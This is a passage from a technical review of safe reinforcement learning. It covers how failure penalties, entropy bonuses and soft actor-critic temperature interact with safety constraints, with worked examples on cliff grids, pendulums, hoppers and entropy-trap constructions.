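Here G is the largest total reward possible after a critical action minus a lower bound on the value of any viable action. E is an upper bound on the discounted entropy the agent can collect after a critical action, and w is the smallest discounted weight the penalty can have. In the two-route example, G is 4, E is 0 because there are no later choices, and w is 1, so the formula again gives 4 + 6.9α. Making δ ten times smaller adds 2.3α/w to the penalty.

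The formula comes from comparing the soft values of critical and viable actions. A critical action has a soft value of at most a constant plus αE − wF, while a viable action has at least a fixed value, whatever the penalty. The softmax converts the difference between these bounds, divided by α, into an upper limit on the probability of the critical action. Requiring that limit to be below δ and taking logarithms gives the formula. The ε part follows because the exponentials of the critical actions' soft values shrink to zero as F grows, so the soft Bellman equation approaches the version restricted to viable actions, which has a unique solution.

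According to Corollary 2, the mode of the policy is completely safe once δ is small enough. With n actions, any δ below 1/n is small enough, because the most probable action always has probability at least 1/n and so can't be a critical one. In the two-route example, the mode takes the long route whenever F is above 4, at any temperature.

A designer who deploys the mode can therefore use a much smaller penalty than one who deploys the random policy. But the agent normally trains with the random policy. With a penalty of 10, an agent that follows the optimal softmax policy takes the short route in about 25 of 10,000 choices at temperature 1 and about 1,800 of 10,000 at temperature 4.

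### Penalty and temperature on a grid

Massiani and colleagues tested this on a five-by-five grid. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and tries to reach the right-hand column. Three squares along the bottom row are a cliff. Each move gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the target or falls, and the discount factor is 0.95. An agent that falls stays at the bottom of the cliff forever, but it still has four actions to choose from and keeps collecting the entropy reward.

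Without entropy, a penalty of about 3.5 is enough. The shortest safe route from the start takes five moves and has a discounted return of −4.5, whereas stepping off the cliff gives −1 minus the penalty. With entropy, the smallest penalty that kept the mode safe rose with the temperature, but Massiani and colleagues plot it on an axis that runs only from about 10 to 16 for temperatures up to 30.

The probability of a fatal step is harder to control. It fell as the penalty rose but grew with the temperature, and any fixed penalty becomes too weak at a high enough temperature. At very high temperatures the agent chooses almost uniformly, so next to the cliff it steps off about a quarter of the time. The penalty needed to make the most likely action safe probably rises more slowly, because the agent collects nearly the full entropy bonus whether it falls or not, so most of the bonus cancels out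 when comparing the two outcomes.

The general formula gives a much larger penalty than necessary here. For δ = 0.001 at temperature 1, the constants in the proof give a penalty of about 123. The proof unnecessarily multiplies the maximum entropy per step by the number of actions, and without that factor the penalty is about 40. Even 40 is probably too high, because it assumes maximum entropy after a fall and none on the safe route.

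### When failure comes late

If disaster comes 20 steps after the fatal action and γ is 0.9, discounting reduces the penalty to 12% of its size when the agent chooses, so the penalty must be about 8 times larger to have the same effect. If the two-route agent has no other choices before the disaster, a failure probability of 0.001 requires a penalty of 90 instead of 10.9 at temperature 1, and 260 instead of 31.6 at temperature 4.

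*Safe Value Functions* illustrates the same effect with a robot on a shelf. Suppose the robot needs five seconds to cross the shelf, loses 1 point per second until it reaches the far end, and gains 1 point per second while falling. If it discounts rewards by a factor of e per second, the penalty for hitting the floor must exceed 4.4 when the fall takes one second and 295 when it takes five. If going over the edge counted as the failure and ended the episode, a penalty of 1 would be enough. The paper therefore recommends penalising the earliest event that makes failure certain.

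A longer planning horizon lowers the threshold only up to a point. For a one-second fall, the threshold is 6.9 when rewards are discounted by a factor of e every half second, 4.2 when this takes 1.5 seconds, and 5.4 when it takes ten. With a long horizon, the points the robot will lose on the way across the shelf also count for more.

Theorem 2 allows such early penalties. The penalised signal must be zero for every viable state-action pair, and on every path from a viable state through a failure, it must become positive before the agent leaves the failure set. If it is positive at the fatal action, the factor of 8 disappears. But designing such a signal requires knowing the viability kernel, which a penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. If the signal is also positive for some viable state-action pairs, it penalises safe behaviour and can change which policy is best.

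Penalizing a safety filter's corrections helps against lost gradients and can also give the agent an approximate warning. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) points out that corrections come before any violation and that their size measures how unsafe the proposed action was.

Thomas and colleagues instead use a learned model of the environment. It predicts the next ten steps from states the agent has visited, so the agent can often learn about an approaching failure without causing one. They set the penalty using their formula and the range of rewards seen so far. In several simulated robot tasks, the agent had far fewer violations than methods that learn without a model, and it earned comparable reward. But the agent learns with soft actor-critic, and the formula leaves out both the entropy bonus and the softmax's unavoidable errors, so the proof doesn't cover the policy they trained.

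### Why not use an enormous penalty?

A very large penalty, such as a million, is risky with a neural network, although in theory a larger penalty does no harm. The network has to represent both the penalty and the ordinary differences in reward. If values range from 10 down to −10,000, an error of 0.1% of that range is about 10, more than the difference of 4 between the two routes. The network may also smooth values across the edge of the viability kernel, which gives nearby safe states low values. *Safe Value Functions* leaves open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety for policies that neural networks represent.

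Large penalties can also slow learning. In a grid world with lava, *ROSARL* (2023) compared penalties between 0 and 5 with one that the agent estimated from experience, and found that the estimate balanced failures and training time well. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) warns that the penalty its own theory recommends may leave no feasible policy. It instead adjusts the penalty during training, much as adaptive multipliers do.

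Random dynamics cause a more basic problem because they can make some failures unavoidable. When the floor in the lava world became more slippery, the agent in *ROSARL* learned a larger penalty but still failed more often because it started next to the lava. If no policy can avoid failure entirely, the size of the penalty matters however large it is. Suppose that the long route fails 1% of the time and a third route, with reward 0, fails 0.9% of the time. With a penalty above 6,000, an agent without an entropy bonus gives up 6 points on every trip to prevent one failure in a thousand trips. That may be the right choice for a plane but not for a robot vacuum cleaner, so it isn't safe to assume that any sufficiently large penalty is suitable.

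### Ending the episode

Many simulators end the episode when the agent fails. The agent then loses all later reward, which deters failure if that reward would have been positive. On the cliff grid, where every move gives a reward of −1, ending the episode encourages failure instead. With neither an entropy bonus nor a failure penalty, the agent would step off the cliff at once to avoid the negative rewards of walking to the target.

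In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) add a low reward as a failure penalty when a violation ends the episode. In deterministic environments, a low enough reward gives the same optimal policy as the constrained problem. The agent also needs less experience, because it doesn't have to learn how to behave after a violation. But it sees a much narrower range of states, from which standard algorithms learn poorly. Sun and colleagues therefore give the policy a learned summary of its context to help it generalise.

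Always ending the episode also prevents the agent from learning how to recover. *CaT* (2024), a method for legged robots, ends it with a probability proportional to the size of the violation relative to the largest recent ones. If a violation has a 25% chance of ending the episode and later rewards are worth 40, the agent loses 10 on average. It loses less for a smaller violation. The algorithm doesn't have to stop the simulation, because it can scale the rewards down by the same probability. With several constraints, it uses the highest of their probabilities. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) points out that this lets a designer add constraints without retuning the others.

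When rewards are negative, this scaling shrinks the penalty during a violation. If a robot loses 4 points for using too much power, a violation with a 50% chance of ending the episode reduces that loss to 2. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, recommend rewriting every such penalty as a bounded reward that is never negative. Their simulated lunar robot, which has four legs and an arm, never violated its hard constraints and spent up to ten times less time violating its soft constraints than an unconstrained version did.

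### Entropy after the end

Ending an episode at failure also cuts off future entropy bonuses. Massiani and colleagues note that this acts as an extra penalty that grows automatically with the temperature. At the bottom of their cliff, the agent can collect discounted entropy bonuses worth about 26 at temperature 1 and 105 at temperature 4. If a fall ended the episode, the agent would lose these bonuses, so the explicit penalty could be smaller.

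However, the agent also loses its randomness bonuses when it finishes its task. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, show this with a chain of five positions in which each step carries a penalty of 0.05 and reaching the end finishes the episode. At temperature 0.2, an agent that acts at random receives a bonus of about 0.14 per step, so it gains about 0.09 for each step it stays in the chain. With the temperature fixed, soft actor-critic almost never learned to finish. In a walking task where the agent loses 100 points if it falls, one agent learned to do the splits and stay there, so the episode continued but the agent did not move forward.

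For continuous actions, entropy can be negative, and the effect then reverses. If an agent chooses uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1, its entropy is log 0.2, or about −1.6, so at temperature 1 it loses 1.6 points on every step. If failure ends the episode, it also stops this loss, so the failure penalty has to outweigh the future entropy losses that the agent avoids by failing.

Yu and colleagues recommend either shifting the entropy bonus so that it averages zero, or using entropy only in the policy update and not in the value estimates. The second option consistently gave top performance in their walking tasks. But either change also removes most or all of the automatic penalty for failure, so the designer has to replace what was lost with an explicit penalty.

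## Can a minimum-entropy requirement be met when few actions are safe?

So far the designer has chosen the temperature by hand. In the usual version of soft actor-critic (SAC), the designer instead chooses a minimum entropy for the policy, and the algorithm finds a temperature that achieves it. This minimum is a second constraint, and it can conflict with the limit on cost in states with few safe actions.

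### The temperature as a multiplier

A good temperature is hard to guess because it depends on the size of the rewards, which differs between tasks and changes as the policy improves. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore replace the entropy bonus with a constraint. The agent maximises expected return subject to

E[−log π(a|s)] ≥ H̄

where H̄ is the entropy target and the left side is the policy's entropy, averaged over states. In the Lagrangian, the multiplier for this constraint appears exactly where the temperature α stood in the maximum-entropy objective, so the multiplier is the temperature. Its update is

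α ← max(0, α − η·(H − H̄))

where H is the current average entropy and η is a step size. The temperature rises while the policy is too predictable and falls while it is too random. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that safe reinforcement learning uses the same construction, with cost in place of entropy.

The method needs no upper limit on entropy. The policy with the highest return in an ordinary MDP is deterministic, so maximizing return normally pushes entropy down to the floor. With no budget and a floor of 0.50, the two-route agent takes the short route 80% of the time, at a temperature of 2.89. Taking the short route 20% of the time, as the budget requires, gives the same entropy, but the floor does not favor it.

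Like most primal-dual implementations, the algorithm alternates single gradient steps on the policy and the multiplier. The convergence result for this shortcut assumes convexity, which does not hold for neural networks, but the method worked well on all the benchmark tasks that Haarnoja and colleagues tried.

### Two multipliers and two critics

SAC-Lagrangian adds a cost limit to this scheme. *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (2024) credits the combination to Ha and colleagues (2020), and Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, write out all its updates. The objective is

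J_r + α·(H − H̄) − λ·(J_c − d)

The price λ and the temperature α follow their usual updates, and two critic networks estimate the action values for reward and cost. After each recorded step, the algorithm moves their estimates towards these targets:

Q_r(s,a): r + γ·(Q_r(s′,a′) − α·log π(a′|s′))

Q_c(s,a): c + γ·Q_c(s′,a′)

Here a′ is a fresh sample from the current policy in the next state. The policy update then favours actions with a high value of Q_r − λ·Q_c − α·log π.

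Only the reward critic includes the entropy term, mainly because the algorithm compares the cost critic's output with the budget, so that output has to be in units of cost. If the cost critic subtracted an entropy bonus, its estimates would be about 50 too low for a policy with an entropy of 0.5 at every step, a temperature of 1 and γ = 0.99. An agent with a true cost of 70 would then seem to be within a budget of 25. The policy update also multiplies the cost estimate by λ, so the effective temperature would change whenever λ did. *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation* (2022) and *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) also include the entropy term only in the reward critic.

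The cost critic must also estimate the cost of the random policy that the agent actually follows. *Action Mapping* defines its critic using the lowest cost available in the next state, which is the cost of being as careful as possible from then on. If the two-route agent faces its choice twice and takes the short route 20% of the time, this critic predicts no cost from the second choice, but the true expected cost is 0.2.

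### When the floor and the budget conflict

Suppose the two-route agent must keep its entropy at 0.6 or above and its expected cost at 0.2 or below. The cost limit caps the probability of the short route at 0.2, so entropy can be at most 0.50. An entropy of 0.6 or above requires a probability between about 0.29 and 0.71, so no policy meets both constraints.

The updates don't detect this conflict. Suppose the temperature starts at 1 and the safety multiplier at 5.39, where the agent takes the short route with probability 0.2, and both are updated with a step size of 0.5. Entropy is 0.1 too low, so the temperature rises to 1.05. This raises the probability of the short route to 0.21, which is above the safety limit, so the safety multiplier rises at the next update. A higher safety multiplier lowers the policy's entropy, which raises the temperature, and a higher temperature makes the agent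 take the short route more often, which raises the safety multiplier again.

The policy soon settles at an unsafe-action probability of about 0.25 and an entropy of 0.56. It violates both constraints, but with equal step sizes it has the smallest sum of squared violations of any policy. The multipliers never settle, and both are above 200 after 10,000 updates. The entropy multiplier acts as the temperature, and at 200 a reward difference of 4 changes the odds between two actions by only 2%, so the agent has almost stopped responding to reward.

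When the safety and entropy constraints can't both be met, the agent violates the one whose multiplier is capped. If the designer caps the safety multiplier and leaves the temperature free, the temperature rises until entropy reaches the required 0.6, and the agent exceeds the safety limit by 44%. If the designer caps the temperature instead, the safety multiplier rises until the agent is within the limit, and entropy stays at 0.50. Capping the temperature is clearly the better choice for a safety constraint.

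Another safe action can remove the conflict. The third route, with reward 2 and cost 0, is useful only as a source of randomness. If the agent takes it about 2% of the time and the short route 20% of the time, entropy reaches 0.6, expected cost stays within the budget, and expected reward falls only from 6.8 to 6.71.

For a single choice among k safe actions of cost 0 and m unsafe actions of cost 1, the highest entropy within a budget d is

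h(d) + (1 − d)·log k + d·log m

where h(d) is the entropy of a choice between two options with probabilities d and 1 − d. (The formula applies when d is no more than the unsafe share of the actions.) With a budget of 0.2 and one unsafe action, the maximum is 0.50 for one safe action and 1.05 for two. With a budget of zero it is log k, so an agent with a single safe action can have no entropy at all.

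### Continuous actions

A policy that is uniform on an interval of width w has density 1/w and entropy ln w, the maximum for that interval. SAC's actions normally run from −1 to 1 in each dimension, so the maximum is ln 2, or about 0.69, per dimension. Haarnoja and colleagues set the target entropy to −1 per action dimension, for example −6 for a simulated robot with six motors.

On the full range this target is easy to meet, since a bell curve with a standard deviation of only 0.09 meets it. But a policy confined to a safe interval of width w can meet it only if ln w ≥ −1, so the interval must be at least 0.37 wide, or 18% of the range. At exactly 0.37 the policy would have to be uniform, so it couldn't favour the best safe action.

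Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, describe a toy problem with a narrower interval. In one state, only actions between −0.1 and 0.1 succeed, and any other action ends the episode with a reward of −20. A policy that stays inside this interval has an entropy of at most ln 0.2, or −1.61. A policy with an entropy of −1 in that state would have to leave the interval in at least 11% of visits. They argue that hard control problems, such as flying a quadrotor, have many states in which only a narrow range of actions works.

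With several action dimensions, the target applies to their total entropy, so free dimensions can make up for a restricted one. If five of six motors can use their full range, the agent can still meet a target of −6 when the safe interval of the sixth is as narrow as 0.00008. At that width, it would have to move the other five motors completely at random.

### What an average over states hides

Haarnoja and colleagues average entropy over states so that the agent can explore where the best action is uncertain and act predictably where one action is clearly better. Averaging also means that a single state with few safe actions rarely makes the whole problem infeasible.

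Suppose a car spends 90% of its time on open road, where every steering action is safe, and 10% on a bridge with a safe interval of width 0.1. The highest possible entropy is 0.69 on the road and −2.30 on the bridge, which averages 0.39, far above the target of −1. The car can therefore meet the target by steering precisely on the bridge and more randomly on the road. The target would be out of reach only if the bridge took up more than 57% of the car's time. A training schedule that moves from open ground to tight spaces could exceed that threshold, and the temperature would then rise in every state, including those with few safe actions.

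An agent can also meet the average entropy target without being careful where it needs to be. A car with an entropy of −1.19 on the road and 0.69 on the bridge averages −1 too, but on the bridge it steers uniformly at random and leaves the safe interval 95% of the time. A designer would notice this only by checking the cost, or the entropy in each state.

The averages also depend on which states they include. SAC averages over a memory of past steps, a million in the experiments of Haarnoja and colleagues, so the average reflects the states that earlier policies visited. Yang and colleagues average the cost critic over the same kind of memory, although the budget formally applies to whole episodes. If cost is undiscounted and spread evenly over an episode, the average stored state has only half of the episode's cost still ahead of it, so this update allows about twice the intended cost.

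A designer who knows the safe set in each state could set the entropy target relative to the set's size, for example at one nat below the logarithm of its width. Every state would then have a safe policy that meets the target, however few actions are safe. An agent with only a cost signal can't use this method because it doesn't know the safe set during training.

### Entropy on a restricted set

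Masking and projection change how often the agent carries out each action, so they change the entropy of its policy. The robot from earlier, which proposed four speeds with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, has an entropy of 1.28. Masking leaves two safe speeds and an entropy of 0.64, and no policy on two actions can exceed 0.69. An algorithm that measured the entropy of the unmasked policy would report that the robot met a minimum of 1, which is impossible with two actions. The policy update in RLPD-GX, the method of Cai and colleagues, has this flaw, so it still rewards randomness among forbidden actions.

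For continuous actions, the equivalent of masking is a truncated density. The algorithm sets the density to zero outside the safe set and divides the rest by Z, the probability that the original policy gave to the safe set. If the original policy is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the safe set is an interval from l to u, the entropy has a closed form:

½·log(2πeσ²) + log Z − (u′φ(u′) − l′φ(l′)) / (2Z)

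Here u′ = (u − μ)/σ, l′ = (l − μ)/σ, and φ is the standard normal density. The robot can choose any speed from 0 to 10 m/s but must stay at or below 4 m/s. If its policy is centred on 7 m/s with a standard deviation of 2 m/s, the entropy is 2.11 before truncation and 0.84 after. The maximum entropy of any policy on the safe interval from 0 to 4 m/s is 1.39.

Leaving out Z also distorts the policy update. Suppose the truncated policy, whose mean speed is 3.1 m/s, drives at 3.5 m/s and this turns out better than average. The correct update raises the centre of the distribution, because 3.5 is above that mean. An update based on the original density lowers the centre, about ten times as strongly, because 3.5 is far below the current centre of 7. Over many samples these errors would cancel if the estimated advantages averaged exactly zero, but learned estimates don't.

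Projection causes a different problem because it puts 93% of the robot's probability on a single speed, 4 m/s. The density there is infinite and the usual entropy is minus infinity, so no entropy target can be met. In *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints*, Kasaura, Miura and colleagues (2023) consider SAC probably incompatible with a policy that includes projection to the nearest safe action. For a variant that moves unsafe proposals towards a central point until they reach the boundary, they define separate entropies for the interior and boundary of the safe set and add them. The relative weight of the two entropies is arbitrary and depends on the units of the actions, so it becomes another setting to tune.

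A simpler option is to treat projection as part of the environment and measure the entropy of the proposals. The entropy is then 2.11 even though the robot drives at exactly 4 m/s most of the time, so the robot can meet a minimum-entropy requirement with very little randomness in its behaviour. With or without a penalty on unsafe proposals, this approach was still among the best three of 13 algorithms under most of the constraints in the benchmark, and Kasaura and colleagues recommend it as a starting point. A smooth mapping that shrinks all proposals into the safe set gives a proper density everywhere, but it did badly under two of the constraints on a simulated arm, so measuring the entropy of the executed actions doesn't guarantee better learning.

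### Approximating truncated policies

The closed form works for intervals. It also works for boxes when the action dimensions are independent, because the entropies of the dimensions add up. Most safe sets have other shapes, for which computing Z exactly takes too much computation. In *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026) approximate a convex set by boxes. The largest box inside the set gives a lower bound on both Z and the entropy, and the smallest box containing the set gives an upper bound. They also combine the bounds, giving the outer box a weight of 1/2ᵈ in d dimensions, because a convex set tends to fill less of its outer box as d grows.

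For a safe set in several separate pieces, the correct entropy is

−Σᵢ wᵢ·log wᵢ + Σᵢ wᵢ·Hᵢ

where wᵢ is the share of probability in piece i and Hᵢ is the entropy within it. The paper's printed formula omits the weights in the second sum. For a uniform policy on two intervals of width 2, it would give 2.08 instead of the correct 1.39. The experiments use only single convex sets, so the slip doesn't affect them.

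The agent also has to draw actions from the truncated policy. The simplest way is to sample from the original policy until an action is safe. For the robot above, this takes about 15 attempts on average, but it could take far longer with a smaller safe set. After 100 failed attempts, Stolz and colleagues' method switches to a random walk inside the safe set. They also show how to differentiate through the walk, which SAC requires.

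The experiments used SAC and PPO to reach a goal among obstacles in two and three dimensions and to stabilise a quadrotor, with ten training runs per algorithm. In both goal-reaching tasks, agents that used the original policy's entropy and probabilities struggled or failed to learn, while those that used exact or approximate values for the truncated policy did much better. On the quadrotor, SAC with box-shaped safe sets learned nothing with the original policy's values but was among the best agents with the truncated policy's exact values. The exception was PPO with more general safe sets on the quadrotor, which did slightly better with the original policy's values than with any of the approximations.

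The case for truncated values is strong, but their accuracy does not fully explain the results. On 6,000 randomly generated test cases, the combined approximation of Z had the lowest typical error, and the outer box had the highest in three or more dimensions. Yet agents trained with the outer box often performed best. Stolz and colleagues suggest that very small values of Z cause numerical problems and that a slight overestimate avoids them. If so, these problems are worst when few actions are safe.

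### Entropy with a limit on tail risk

A limit on the worst episodes leaves even less room for randomness than a limit on average cost. The table shows several forms of a 0.2 limit applied to the two-route agent.

| Limit of 0.2 on | Highest probability of the short route | Highest entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| CVaR, worst half of episodes | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| CVaR, worst tenth of episodes | 0.02 | 0.10 |
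| Cost of every episode | 0 | 0 |

An entropy target that is compatible with a budget on expected cost can thus become impossible when the designer switches to CVaR.

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) combines an entropy bonus with a CVaR limit over the worst half of episodes. Three pairs of reward critics include the entropy term. The algorithm adds random noise to their updates (the "Langevin" part), which keeps the critics different and helps them avoid fragile solutions. A separate cost critic, without the entropy term or the noise, learns the whole distribution of future cost. The policy maximises reward value plus entropy minus λ times the estimated CVaR.

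The multiplier λ is updated using the CVaR of recent episodes' costs rather than the critic's estimate, so a critic that underestimates cost can't keep λ too low. CVaR is the average cost of the worst episodes, which is never below the average over all episodes, so λ also rises at least as fast, or falls at least as slowly, as it would with expected cost.

The evaluation covers ten simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25 and five training runs per method. The table shows the average return on five of the tasks, with average cost in brackets.

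| Task | Safe Langevin SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | Best other method within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,104 (3.6) | 1,707 (13.7) | 2,846 (10.6) |
| Walker2d | 3,004 (5.1) | 2,582 (28.2) | 2,873 (23.6) |
| Hopper | 1,293 (12.5) | 935 (18.6) | 1,040 (15.4) |
| Car, reaching goals | 22.2 (10.1) | 11.9 (17.3) | 23.9 (21.5) |
| Point robot, circling | 46.7 (19.2) | 71.6 (29.0) | 69.6 (4.0) |

Safe Langevin SAC kept its average cost within the limit on all ten tasks, while SAC-Lagrangian exceeded it on four. Safe Langevin SAC had the lowest cost on seven tasks, counting one tie. Among methods that stayed within the limit, it had the highest return on four tasks, all of which involved running robots. On the circling task, another method's return was about 50% higher and its cost was a fifth as large. Training Safe Langevin SAC on Ant took 6.6 hours, compared with 5.6 for SAC-Lagrangian.

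These figures are weak evidence about whether a policy can stay random and still meet the cost limit, because Keswani and colleagues ran each policy deterministically during testing. They also don't list a temperature or an entropy target among their settings. In a separate driving simulation, every method stayed above the cost limit of 0.1, which they attribute to unpredictable traffic. If no policy can meet that limit, the constraint's multiplier keeps rising throughout training, as it does for the two-route agent with an impossible entropy floor.

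## Does rewarding randomness steer a policy away from danger or toward it?

An entropy bonus affects where an agent goes as well as how randomly it acts, because soft action values include the bonuses the agent will collect later. A state that allows a lot of randomness is therefore worth more than one that allows little. In 2025, Massiani and colleagues found that the bonus keeps an agent away from failure, but Zhang and colleagues found that it can draw an agent into states from which success is impossible.

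### Entropy as a count of safe actions

A policy confined to safe actions has an entropy of at most the logarithm of their number, which is 1.39 for four safe actions and 1.10 for three. If an agent keeps four safe actions instead of three at every step forever, with γ = 0.9 and a temperature of 1, the difference is worth

(log 4 − log 3) / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 2.9

units of reward. With γ = 0.99 it is worth 29.

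Suppose an agent moves between open ground and the edge of a cliff and maximises entropy alone. On open ground all four actions are safe, and one of them leads to the edge. At the edge three actions are safe, of which one leads back to open ground and two lead along the edge. With γ = 0.9 and a temperature of 1, the soft value of open ground is 0.45 higher than that of the edge. The agent moves from open ground to the edge with probability 0.18, compared with 0.25 for an agent that chooses uniformly among the safe actions, and leaves the edge with probability 0.43, compared with 0.33. As a result, it spends 30% of its time at the edge instead of 43%.

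The agent still visits the edge because ruling out the move there would leave it only three actions on open ground too. Massiani and colleagues describe this as a general pattern in which the optimal policy makes actions that lead towards heavily constrained states less likely without ruling them out, and the effect weakens with distance. The policy's mode steers away from these states more strongly, and in the example the most probable action at the edge is to leave.

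*A Learnable Safety Measure* had already proposed counting the viable actions in each state. Massiani and colleagues use a small counterexample to show a flaw in adding up that count along a path. A state gets credit for an action that leads straight to a state where failure is almost unavoidable, as long as the agent never takes that action. Entropy credits an action only if the policy takes it with some probability, and the policy's value then includes what happens afterwards.

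Raising the temperature never lowers the discounted entropy of the optimal policy. To see this, let π₁ and π₂ be optimal at temperatures α₁ < α₂, with expected returns G₁ and G₂ and discounted entropies S₁ and S₂. Each policy is at least as good as the other at its own temperature:

G₁ + α₁S₁ ≥ G₂ + α₁S₂

G₂ + α₂S₂ ≥ G₁ + α₂S₁

Adding the two lines gives (α₂ − α₁)(S₂ − S₁) ≥ 0, so S₂ is at least S₁. As the temperature grows without bound, the policy approaches the one that maximises entropy within the viability kernel, regardless of reward.

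This proves that an agent with a higher temperature keeps more actions available, but not that it fails less often when something disturbs its actions. Massiani and colleagues support the second claim with experiments and leave a precise theory of it to future work.

### The cliff, the pendulum and the hopper

The first experiment uses a fenced version of the five-by-five cliff grid described earlier. The agent cannot enter the cliff, so the squares next to it have three actions instead of four. In the target column the agent keeps all four actions and continues to collect entropy. As the temperature rises, the most probable route moves away from the cliff and takes longer to reach the target. With no reward, an agent that starts on the right heads for the target column, but one that starts on the left heads for the top-left corner. It does so even though the target would offer more entropy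 in the long run, because the way there passes through squares that offer less entropy.

The other two experiments test the policy's mode under noise that was absent from training. Massiani and colleagues trained SAC 25 times at each of ten fixed temperatures, then added a random disturbance to every action and counted how many of 100 episodes ended without failure.

The pendulum starts upright and fails if it tilts by 90° or more, which incurs a 90-point penalty. The reward is highest at a tilt of 40°, but with the simulator's standard constants, the motor can hold a tilt of about 24° at most, and near that angle it has almost no torque left. Agents trained at higher temperatures settled closer to upright, which lowered their reward but left them more torque for absorbing disturbances.

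The table shows the average share of episodes without a failure. The hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and for staying healthy, meaning roughly upright. It receives a large penalty if it stops being healthy (500 points in the paper's text, 300 in its table of settings). Noise of 50% means disturbances of up to half the largest action the motors accept.

| Task and noise | α = 0.1 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.9 | α = 1.0 |
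|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 50% | 16% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum, 100% | 0% | 28% | 66% | 61% |
| Hopper, none | 93% | 96% | 96% | 89% |
| Hopper, 50% | 31% | 67% | 95% | 83% |
| Hopper, 100% | 0% | 9% | 34% | 48% |

The effect on the pendulum is large and consistent. The hopper results vary much more between runs and don't improve steadily with temperature. At 50% noise, success falls from 67% at a temperature of 0.4 to 54% at 0.5. At high temperatures, some hoppers learned a slow forward gait, while others learned to stand still and collect only the reward for staying healthy. Massiani and colleagues describe standing still as arguably the most robust behaviour, and also as a sign that a high temperature can prevent an agent from doing its task. Counting only failures doesn't separate robust hopping from standing still, so some of the 95% may come from robots that never hopped.

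A higher temperature could also help because it makes the agent act more randomly during training, so the agent fails more often near a boundary and its value estimates include those failures. In a textbook version of the cliff task, an agent that learns the value of its own occasionally random behaviour keeps away from the edge, while one that learns the value of perfect behaviour walks along it. This cannot explain the result on the fenced cliff, where the agent keeps its distance even though it cannot fall. Both effects are present on the pendulum and the hopper.

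Yu and colleagues' results suggest that the number of future options may matter less on such tasks than the fenced cliff implies. With entropy only in the policy update, as they recommend, the agent still acted randomly but earned no extra reward for reaching states with more options. Its robustness to changes in the environment was comparable or better. This isn't a direct test, because their comparison concerns task performance rather than a safety constraint. Massiani and colleagues also report only one failure penalty per robot task, so it is unclear whether a low-temperature agent with a larger penalty would have done as well.

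### A dead end with room to spare

An older argument that entropy protects an agent depends on what happens after failure. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) studies agents whose only goal is to keep the entropy of their future actions and states high. The paper models death as a state where the only action is "stay". Such a state offers no further entropy, so the agents avoid it. They even avoid a room with many actions if it also contains many such states. The argument does not apply if a doomed agent still has many actions to choose from.

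Zhang and colleagues illustrate this possibility with a toy problem in which actions are numbers from −1 to 1. If the agent's first action is negative, it goes to a good state. Otherwise, it goes to a dead end. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 earn a reward of 1, and all others earn −20. In the dead end, every action earns −1. An ordinary agent should go to the good state and keep its actions there between −0.1 and 0.1.

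At a temperature of 1, the soft value of each state is the logarithm of an integral over its actions. In the good state, the costly actions contribute almost nothing, which leaves an interval of width 0.2 with a reward of 1. In the dead end, all actions count equally, so the width is 2:

good state: log(0.2 · e¹) = 1 − 1.61 = −0.61

dead end: log(2 · e⁻¹) = −1 + 0.69 = −0.31

Multiplying by the discount factor of 0.99 gives −0.603 and −0.304, the figures in the paper's appendix. The dead end gives 2 less reward but 2.30 more entropy, so it has the higher soft value.

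The exact optimal policy therefore goes to the dead end 57% of the time. SAC did worse in practice. Its first-move policy is a single bell curve, which settled in the middle of the half that leads to the dead end. In the good state, SAC had learned a bell curve much narrower than the safe interval, so it collected even less entropy there than it could have. (The appendix gives the values under these learned policies as −1.70 for the good state and −0.49 for the dead end. The means and widths it reports seem to give about −1.20 and −0.31, but the dead end has the higher value either way.) PPO, trained without an entropy bonus, learned to go to the good state.

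The two soft values are equal when 2 = α · log 10, at a temperature of about 0.87 (0.86 if the final rewards are discounted by 0.99). Below that temperature, the good state has the higher soft value, but the agent still sometimes enters the dead end.

| Temperature | Probability of the dead end |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0005 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.78 |

More generally, the dead end has the higher soft value if α times the logarithm of the ratio of the two widths exceeds the difference in reward. These logarithms add up across motors. If success requires each of four motors to stay within a tenth of its range, a reward difference of 2 outweighs the entropy only at temperatures below about 0.22. The entropy gains also add up over time. At a temperature of 0.2, an agent gains up to 4.6 from entropy if it can act freely for ten steps before it fails instead of keeping one motor within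 a tenth of its range.

Zhang and colleagues prove that lowering the temperature cannot remove every trap of this kind. At any positive temperature, some dead-end reward is lower than the reward for success but still high enough to mislead the agent. At a temperature of 0.2, any dead-end reward between 0.54 and 1 misleads it. Such a trap does little harm, however, because the agent loses at most 0.46 in reward.

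### Adding traps to any problem

Zhang and colleagues show how large the loss can become by proving a theorem about a construction they call an entropy bifurcation extension. The construction takes any MDP with continuous actions and a target state s, and changes the MDP in three steps.

1. Between s and each possible next state s′, insert a new intermediate state.
2. In the intermediate state, let one interval of actions lead on to s′ and let another interval lead to a new terminal state, where the episode ends.
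3. Choose the widths of the two intervals and the reward in the terminal state.

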